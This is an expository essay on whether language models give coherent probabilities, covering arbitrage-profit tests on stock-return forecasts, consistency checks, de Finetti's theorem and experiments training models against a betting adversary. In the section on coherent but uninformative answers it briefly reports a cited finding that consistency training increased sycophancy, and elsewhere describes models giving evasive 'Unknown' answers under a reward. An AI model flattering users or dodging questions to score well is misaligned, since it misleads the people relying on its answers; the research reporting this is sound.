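In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a claim on each range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a claim on the two together for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, she collects exactly what she owes, and otherwise nobody pays, so she keeps 0.0111 either way. The three answers would be consistent if the first two rose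 by 0.0111 and the last fell by the same amount.

### Fourteen questions about a stock

Each model received a stock's returns for the previous 60 trading days, without the stock's name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the returns by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the stock usually moves in a day. They split the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers, as when different users ask related questions.

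The sample had 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. All but 19,600 of the study's 365,100 questions went to one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Early tests had suggested it was unusually coherent, and OpenAI had released it just before the sample began, so its training data couldn't have included the returns.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.0021, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. A program that answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25, because four ranges share a total probability of 1, so at least one must have 0.25 or less. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days.

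The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ran from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different arbitrage profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. One reason is that daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each range would still score about 0.205. Squaring also shrinks small mistakes, so a probability off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

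More coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation may come from memorization, since the training data for several models included the sample period. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent.

### Joint events and stray remarks

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes a model's answers conflict. In one experiment they showed it two stocks, A and B, and asked 14 questions about each and 16 about both, such as how likely it is that A falls below −1 while B ends at 1 or above. Adding the joint questions raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the average profit in the one-stock test.

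Part of that increase is automatic, because extra questions can only help the bettor. Another comparison therefore used only sets of eight questions. In "linked" sets, four joint answers had to add up to one of the other answers. For example, the probability that A falls below −1 must equal the sum of its joint probabilities with B's four ranges. In "dispersed" sets, the joint questions were spread out so that none of these sums was complete. Arbitrage profit was higher for linked sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for one stock on two days. In the two-stock case, the linked and dispersed sets cover the same 16 joint questions overall. The difference therefore seems to come from what the bettor can do with the answers, and it doesn't show that the model is worse at answering linked questions.

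Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, raising the arbitrage profit by up to about ten times. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning or of a phone battery at 70 percent, and used the same note with all 14 questions. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one whose writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". A model that gave the note any weight would have raised its probability both for an event and for the event's opposite. A coherent forecaster who took optimism as a hint about the stock would raise some probabilities and lower others.

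Giving the model a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made them much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also made them less coherent. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions, and averaging the repetitions improved coherence only modestly.

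Asking all 14 questions in one message nearly removed the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. But this is a much easier test. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that a model given all the options together can make its answers coherent "via simple arithmetic". It can choose four numbers that add up to 1 and calculate the other ten from them, even if those four differ from the answers it would have given separately.

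Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked it ten related questions about each of 160 items, such as whether a medical study supports a claim. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, and asking all ten questions together made no difference. Perhaps Jev can't compare its answers before returning them, but its design isn't public.

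### Checking selected relations

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had already used a bettor to test models on forecasting questions. They chose ten relations that coherent forecasts must satisfy. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, a paraphrase must get the same probability as the original, and conditional probabilities must follow the multiplication rule.

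Their bettor trades against Hanson's logarithmic market maker, with b set to 1 dollar. Each question has its own market, which opens at the model's stated probability. If the model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, she moves both prices to 0.5 and receives ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4), or 4.1 cents, whether or not it rains. This measure is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. For a statement and its negation, probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 allow a profit of 5.7 cents, while 0.5 and 0.6 allow 1.0 cent, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure, arbitrage profit, is 0.05 for both pairs.

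The larger difference is that Paleka and colleagues check one relation at a time, while the linear program uses every relation among the questions asked. A program that always answers 0.5 passes the checks on negation and paraphrase but has an arbitrage profit of 0.25 on the 14 stock questions. Jev's results also depend on which relation is checked. When asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which applies, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, a larger error than for negation. But checking selected relations is easier for ordinary questions about politics or science, where nobody has a complete list of the possible states.

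OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, allowed a profit of at least 1 cent on more than half of the negation checks. Models with smaller violations tended to forecast better. The correlation between total violations and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. Errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so coherence predicted accuracy only slightly better than general ability did. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities were far more informative, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, than violations of the negation rule, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

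### Why incoherence costs accuracy

Under Hanson's rule, a trader's profit is the improvement she makes in the forecast's logarithmic score. The bettor is sure to gain 4.1 cents, so 0.5 and 0.5 is a more accurate forecast than 0.6 and 0.6, whether or not it rains. It also has a lower squared error in both cases. With 0.6 and 0.6, one probability misses by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, and the squares add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With 0.5 and 0.5, they add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

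De Finetti proved the general result for squared error. Any incoherent forecast has a coherent rival with a smaller total error in every state, and no forecast beats a coherent one in this way. The proof uses the same geometry as the fundamental theorem:

1. Plot a forecast as a point with one coordinate for each event. Each state is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent forecasts fill the convex hull of these state points.
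2. The squared error in a state is the squared distance from the forecast to that state's point.
3. Let f be an incoherent forecast and g the nearest point in the hull. As in the earlier proof, a flat surface through g, at right angles to the line from f to g, separates f from the hull.
4. Every state's point is therefore closer to g than to f, and moving to g reduces the squared error by at least the squared distance between f and g. For the rain forecast, this is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

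Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend the result to every continuous proper scoring rule by replacing squared distance with a measure that suits the rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state their real belief. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that a condition weaker than continuity is enough.

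The result depends on the scoring rule being proper. Absolute error is not proper, because someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.6 can lower her expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by stating 0.65. It can also reward incoherence. If exactly one of three outcomes will happen, a forecast of 1/3 for each has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever one happens, while an incoherent forecast of 0 for each has a total error of 1.

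*Scoring rules* objects that this makes the argument for probabilities circular, because the rules that support it already favour probabilities. Changing the exponent in the squared error from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99 undoes the argument. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that all beliefs should be probabilities, but it matters less to someone who already scores forecasts by squared or logarithmic error, as most studies of language models do.

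The guarantee covers only the total error, so correcting an incoherent forecast can make an individual answer worse. For example, if the chance of rain is 0.6, changing forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to 0.5 each makes the answer about rain less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to repair a model's forecasts automatically. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, put several related questions to GPT-4o-mini and replaced its answer to the original question with the price that the bettor would have set. The repaired forecasts were more coherent on the relations used for the repair, but not reliably more accurate or more coherent on other relations. The theorem doesn't guarantee greater accuracy here, because the program kept only the answer to the original question.

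Training a model for accuracy seems to improve its coherence more than repairing its coherence improves its accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of past forecasting questions. Its violations on the same checks fell by 15 percent overall, although it did worse on negation. Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence, however. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models with apparently good calibration gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31 percent of the time.

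Newer models can be quite coherent even when they answer related questions separately. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records and asked for probabilities with known right answers. In one item, the question was whether a textile plant would close, and the evidence included a report from a newspaper that might be careful or careless. The probability of closure should equal the average of its probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than 2 percentage points from the weighted averages calculated from their other answers. These two models also wrote the least reasoning of the seven, so longer reasoning doesn't explain their coherence.

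In every model, larger disagreements between answers went with larger errors, so a user can treat incoherence as a warning before anyone knows the outcome. Part of this link is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the disagreement doesn't show which answer to trust. When answers differed widely, the direct answer was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the better one for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

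### Are the answers beliefs?

A model can have an arbitrage profit of zero even if its forecasts are uninformed, like those of the forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150 percent. If returns followed a bell curve, a model that was certain every return would fall in the top range would have a Brier score of about 0.48, more than twice that of the least accurate model in the study. Andrews and Sarkar add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs in any meaningful sense.

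The same model can produce different probabilities depending on how researchers read them. Li and colleagues calculated how likely the open model Qwen3.8-27B was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", and also asked it to write down a probability. The probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average by the first method and 1.05 by the second. By the first method, "no" was more likely than "yes" for both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. A Dutch book against one set of probabilities therefore needn't work against the other.

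Another approach is to compare a model's statements with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate session, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, knowing the decision as well shouldn't help predict the diagnosis. But if a model gives many patients a probability of 30 percent and recommends treatment mostly for those who turn out to be ill, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin and colleagues found such information, though little in the strongest models. The test doesn't require knowledge of how the model values each outcome, which an observer of the risk-averse trader would have needed.

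Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model for 16 different outputs on each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Stated probabilities matched the inferred number fairly well in these models, but less well in weaker ones.

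This is better evidence of belief than coherence alone, because numbers invented to satisfy the rules of probability would not be expected to predict decisions. It doesn't show exactly how strong the belief is, because the stated probabilities set the scale for the inferred number in the main test. A model that always overstated its confidence in the same way could still look consistent.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred belief can change as it reasons about a case, so two sessions of the same model may end up with different beliefs. A bettor could profit from that difference by trading with both sessions, even if each is coherent. Such differences probably explain little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeated its answer when asked the same question in a new session.

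## A language model trained against a bettor

An agent in the world may never meet anyone who exploits it, but a developer can train a language model against a bettor who tries to. If training penalises the model for every cent the bettor could be sure of winning, its answers should become harder to exploit. The bettor's sure profit doesn't depend on how events turn out, so the developer doesn't need to know the outcomes, but the penalty also can't steer the model towards the truth.

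In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes penalties of this kind for three sorts of answers. The penalty for probabilities is the arbitrage profit from the stock-return test. The penalty for choices that divide a budget among states is the score based on Echenique and Saito's test, and the penalty for ordinary purchases comes from a theorem by the economist Afriat. Suppose a model buys basket A when basket B costs 90 percent of its budget, and later, at other prices, buys B when A costs 80 percent. If the model always prefers having more, no utility function explains both choices. Shrinking both budgets by a tenth would put B just out of reach the first time and remove the contradiction, so the penalty is 0.1.

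A program would write such problems, give them to the model and calculate the penalty from the answers alone. A second model could look for the problems on which the first does worst. Andrews would keep the role fixed within each set of problems, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree. Within a role, he would count a different answer to a reworded problem as a violation.

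He wants these penalties to supplement other training, not replace it, because they don't determine which beliefs and goals a model ends up with. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the conditions for expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program scores a whole set of answers exactly, so it may give a less noisy training signal than a second model that has learned to judge them.

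Neither work trained a model this way. Daniel Dragonevskiy did, in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*.

### Bettors who trade only a few claims

Dragonevskiy limits the bettor to k claims at a time. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win a race, and a model prices each of them at 0.4. A bettor who can trade only two of these claims can't guarantee a profit, because the two prices add to 0.8 and at most one of the claims pays. A bettor who can trade all three can sell one of each for a total of 1.20 and pay out 1, for a profit of 0.20, or about 0.07 per dollar staked.

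Limiting bets to small groups of claims makes it practical to check a model. Deciding whether any Dutch book exists is NP-complete, but a thousand claims contain only about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and a computer can check each group separately. The logical inductor's traders are limited in computing time instead.

Dragonevskiy uses the limit to define understanding. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no bettor limited to k claims can guarantee a profit of more than ε per dollar staked. The bettor may trade logically related claims, or the same claim in different wordings that the model prices differently. He acknowledges that this definition covers only how claims relate to each other, not whether the words refer to anything in the world. He predicts that a model trained against bettors who trade pairs will become coherent on new pairs, but not on patterns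 that involve three claims.

He also applies the idea to long arguments. If a conclusion follows from ten premises and a model prices each premise at 0.99, it has to price the conclusion at 0.90 or more. If it charged 0.85, a bettor could buy the conclusion and sell all ten premises for a sure profit of at least 5 cents. Dragonevskiy adds that a model can also lose money by being overconfident about a conclusion. A bettor can exploit a high price only if the model's other prices set an upper limit on it. The premises' prices alone don't set one, because a conclusion can be true even when its premises are false.

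### One claim at two prices

Wording matters because language models learn mainly by predicting text, and Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect predictor can be open to a Dutch book. Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. The first always asserts that one mountain is higher than another, and the second always denies it. The first writes 60 percent of her passages in a formal style and the rest in a casual one. The second does the reverse, so the correlation between style and author is 0.2.

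The first author wrote 60 percent of all the formal passages, so a perfect predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that a passage will assert the claim after a formal opening, and 0.4 after a casual one. If we treat these numbers as prices, a bettor can sell the claim for 60 cents in the formal style and buy it for 40 cents in the casual style, and she keeps 20 cents whichever mountain is higher. Dragonevskiy measures profit per pair of tickets (one sold, one bought) in his theorem, which gives 0.2 here, and per dollar of total stake in his experiments, which gives 0.1. In general, if the correlation is ρ, the prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and each pair earns ρ.

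The prices are coherent within each style, because the claim and its denial add up to 1 (0.6 and 0.4 in the formal style, 0.4 and 0.6 in the casual one). Across styles they break the law of one price, which requires two claims with the same payoffs to have the same price. A larger model or more text won't remove the difference between styles, because the usual training rewards it. A predictor that assigns the claim 0.6 in the formal style and 0.4 in the casual one has an average log loss of 0.673 per passage, compared with 0.693 for one that assigns 0.5 in both.

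The predictor hasn't made a mistake, because in this text the style is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that when someone questions a finished model, the user chooses the style, so it carries no information about mountains. A developer who wants the same answer in both styles therefore has to add something to the training that compares them.

That is a good reply about what users need, but it also means that 0.6 was the probability that the author of a formal passage would assert the claim about the mountains, not a price for the claim itself. Tickets on what two different passages assert are bets on different claims, so a bettor who sells one and buys the other can lose. She has a Dutch book only if we read the predictions as answers about the mountains. Requiring the two prices to be equal also doesn't determine what they should be, since a model is equally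 safe if it quotes 0.5, 0.9 or 0 in both styles.

### Four models before training

Dragonevskiy first measured how exploitable existing models were. He tested Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and SmolLM3 at 3 billion. He wrote 600 small groups of claims, some about real facts, such as capitals and mountain heights, and others about invented things. The main groups tested negation, paraphrase, claims joined by "and", and chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". Each model answered 9,360 questions in Russian and English. He took each model's probabilities from how likely it was to begin its answer with each option.

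Before each experiment, he wrote down in a dated file what would count as success or failure. For this one, he decided that he would abandon the project if the median profit per dollar staked was below 0.05 for every model. The first row shows that every model's median was below 0.05.

| Profit per dollar staked | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | SmolLM3, 3 billion |
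| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All main patterns (median) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Negation, Russian yes/no (median) | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Negation, English true/false (median) | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Same claim in both formats (mean) | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

He accepted the verdict for that measure, but then found that the overall median had hidden large profits. A model that confidently answers yes to everything prices every statement at 1, so its prices are consistent for paraphrases, "and" and chains, and inconsistent only for negation. The smallest model's median profit on negation in Russian was close to the maximum of 0.5, which a bettor earns when a model gives a statement and its negation the same answer with certainty.

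The other large profits came from asking about the same claim in both formats. The 7-billion-parameter model was inconsistent mainly about facts it seemed not to have learned. The median profit from negation and paraphrase was zero for capitals and ages, 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. In Dragonevskiy's terms, the model understands "is the capital of" but not "is higher than".

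The two-author theorem would lead us to expect the gap between formats, but a model might also answer differently in Russian and English because it knows one language better. Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so he treated it as a reason to run new experiments with new criteria.

A later check made some of the low profits less reassuring. He scored every price on a scale from 0, for a price of 0.5, to 1, for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question. The score that 90 percent of its answers exceeded ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, depending on the pattern, and even 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 or 0.05. Part of its coherence therefore came from being nearly certain about almost everything. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more certain about real facts than about invented ones, as an honest forecaster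 would be.

### Coherent but uninformative

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model eight times, using four random seeds for each of two methods. The control runs learned to answer yes or no to questions about real facts. The other runs received the same training plus a penalty equal to the bettor's profit. The bettor could trade a statement against its negation, or a claim in Russian against the same claim in English. A formula gives the bettor's best trade, so the training didn't need a second model to find it.

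| | Untrained | Control | With the bettor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit on negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| New facts correct | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Chain questions correct | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

The control runs became more accurate but less coherent on negation. In the four runs trained against the bettor, the incoherence on negation almost disappeared, but accuracy was lower on average and varied widely between runs. One run answered 85.5 percent of the new facts and 97.5 percent of the chain questions correctly, about as well as the control. Two others fell to the level of guessing on the chain questions.

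Dragonevskiy found that some models failed by pricing everything at 0.5, while others gave extreme prices that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth. A bettor can't profit from either kind of model, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and so do 0.99 for a false claim and 0.01 for its true negation. Both kinds had also learned from the labelled facts, but no part of the training scored the claims in the bettor's trades against the truth.

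Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect this difficulty whenever developers train a model for consistency, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They also cite an experiment where consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

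### Adding a term for accuracy

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy also scored the model's prices for the claims in the bettor's trades. If a claim has a known answer t, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, a model that prices it at p gets an extra penalty of 0.5(p − t)². The answer for the claim's negation is 1 − t. Claims about invented things had no such penalty, because the model should price them at 0.5.

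He reduced the weight on the bettor's profit from 1 to 0.3 and did ten runs with each method. He tested each model every 200 steps on a separate set of facts and trades, and kept the best version. In a later experiment, he trained a third group with the accuracy term but without the bettor, to separate the effects of the two.

| Training | Profit on negation (median) | Profit across formats (mean) |
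| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only (control) | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

With both additions, the models answered 84.8 percent of new facts correctly, compared with 83.2 percent for the control. On chain questions they scored 91.4 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for the control. The experiment met every criterion, though only eight of the ten runs avoided collapse, which was the minimum required.

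Four more runs with the bettor's weight back at 1 averaged 95.1 percent on chain questions, so the lower weight doesn't explain the recovery. Keeping the best version of each model may explain part of it, because a run could then collapse later without losing its earlier, better version.

The accuracy term alone cut the profit on negation by a factor of 2.4, presumably because it scores a statement and its negation against opposite answers. The bettor cut it by a further factor of about 80. Only the bettor reduced the profit across formats. The models still made mistakes on new facts, and they could be wrong about a fact in one language and right about it in the other. That left a gap to exploit, which a model that was right about everything in both languages would not have.

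Even in the best group, prices for the same claim still differed between the two formats by about 8 cents on average, based on the profit of 0.041 per dollar staked. In the control group, they differed by 23 cents.

In all ten runs, the models also became more coherent on chains of three comparisons, although the bettor had traded only pairs and Dragonevskiy had expected no benefit on chains. The average profit on these chains was 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 for the untrained model and 0.020 for the control. In the earlier experiment, there was no clear improvement on claims joined by "and". The transfer seems to depend more on whether the bettor had traded claims containing the same words than on how many claims a pattern involves.

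Replacing the model's prices with the nearest coherent ones takes less compute than training the model. When Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained model, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs of wordings. Averaging two answers makes them agree, but if the model is close to guessing, the average may be no nearer to the truth. Paleka and colleagues got similar results with their automatic repairs.

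### A bettor that learns, and other models

In these experiments, the program that generated the claims also gave the bettor a list of which ones contradicted each other. Ordinary text comes with no such list, so Dragonevskiy tried a bettor that had to learn which claims to trade. This bettor, a small neural network, divided its stake among eight pairs of claims. Four pairs could guarantee a profit, and the other four were decoys that never could, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's inputs were the prices and a few surface features, including whether the claims shared words and whether one contained a negation.

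This bettor learned to put 75 percent of its stake on the genuine pairs, up from about 50 percent. The language model trained against it ended with a profit of 0.000 on negation and 0.041 across formats, and answered 83.6 percent of new facts correctly. These results are close to those with the exact bettor, although the model answered only 73.5 percent of chain questions correctly. Shared words are probably a strong clue in this set-up, so finding contradictions in free text would be a much harder test.

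The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave mixed results. In four runs with each method, the profit on negation fell from 0.118 to 0.000, and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the halving Dragonevskiy required. One run's accuracy on new facts collapsed to 51.3 percent and another run narrowly missed the stability standard, so the experiment failed on both accuracy and stability. He then tried halving the bettor's weight in two runs and raising the weight of the accuracy term from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others. All four runs trained without problems, which is encouraging, but two runs per change are too few to show that either is reliable.

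He also repeated the main experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different developer, using six runs for each method. The profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on new facts rose from 77.6 percent in the control to 82.2 percent. The median profit on negation fell from 0.086 to almost zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Some pairs must therefore have remained highly exploitable, which the median does not show. The same may be true of the 0.0015 for Qwen.

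The trained Phi models also did well when negation was phrased as "it is false that" instead of the "it is not the case that" used in training. The bettor's median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control. The profit was far lower still with the training phrase, so the models had partly learned the phrase itself, but most of the improvement carried over to the new one.

### Learning from outcomes

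A model can also become more coherent when developers train it only to be accurate. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, this way. They turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 training questions, such as which country would host the COP30 climate conference, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. For each question, the model received a reward based on its answer and its stated probability. The reward did not depend on how its answers to related questions compared with one another.

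The model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks nevertheless fell by 15 percent. Chandak and colleagues report 44 percent in their main text, but their detailed results support the smaller figure. The improvement was uneven, with profits falling by 75 percent on claims joined by "and" and by 33 percent on paraphrases, but rising by 46 percent on negation. Dragonevskiy's control runs also got worse on negation as they learned facts. A perfectly accurate model would be coherent, but a moderate gain in accuracy needn't improve every relation between a model's answers.

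Chandak and colleagues also had trouble with uninformative answers. Their model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right. One possible reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a probability r of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = r, and that expected reward is r². A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with q = 0. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. When Chandak and colleagues added 1 to the reward for each correct answer, the same guess earned 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

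### Where the content comes from

Dragonevskiy writes that someone who coherently believed in a flat earth would be safe from every logical bettor, and that knowledge enters his training only through the accuracy term. The first point is right, but the labels can't be the models' only source of knowledge. His models correctly answered more than 80 percent of questions about new facts, and learning one country's capital doesn't reveal another's. Much of what they knew must have come from the text they had learned to predict before he trained them.

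*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation between coherence and accuracy in models that update on new data. Replacing a model's current prediction with the average of its expected later predictions "removes inconsistency, not inaccuracy". In experiments on choosing which data to collect, incoherence led formulas that should have agreed to select different data, but the harm from this depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

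Learning to predict text doesn't guarantee true content either. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports on very small models trained on text that was half correct and half false. When all the errors followed one rule, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one in only 47 percent of pairs. When the errors followed ten different rules, this rose to 90 percent because each false answer was now rarer than the correct one. The models hadn't become better at recognising the truth, since the correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all the false answers together, fell from 48 to 39 percent. A single consistent falsehood that appears as often as the truth can therefore end up with about the same price.

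Some methods make a model more accurate without labels by making its answers fit together. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), these methods work when the original model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. Kim and colleagues' training against drift similarly took its targets from the model's own later predictions. If the original model is badly wrong, such training has nothing to correct it with.

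Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find what a model already believes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a search through a model's internal activity for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. A second condition excludes signals that give 0.5 to both. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary signals can pass this test. For example, a signal could mark every statement about Europe as true and its negation as false, and do the reverse for the rest of the world. In their experiments, the search found the most prominent signal, which wasn't always knowledge. They expect later methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is imitating. The two-author example has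 this problem too, since the perfect predictor's prices describe what the authors would say.

A training objective can select one distribution if it requires more than consistency. Potash describes LawZero's proposal for a system called Scientist AI. Its objective penalises inconsistency but reaches its minimum only at the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that results from conditioning on the data. Developers choose the data and the starting assumptions that determine this posterior.

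Training against the bettor seems to give a model something closer to a single opinion about each claim, whereas a model that predicts two disagreeing authors lacks one. This is a reason to call the prices the model's own, but it isn't sufficient, because a model that prices every claim at 0.5 also has a single opinion about each one. Dragonevskiy measured only how likely each answer was, and didn't test whether the model relies on these probabilities to make decisions, which Smolin and Wilder did test in other models.

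Developers can train for that kind of agreement directly. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had models imitate biased random processes and report how biased their own choices were. On new cases, the reports explained 24 percent of the variation in the models' actual bias before training and 64 percent after. The method can change either the report or the behaviour to make the two match. When it changes the behaviour, a stated probability that didn't describe the model before training can become the model's actual probability, because the model has learned to act on it.
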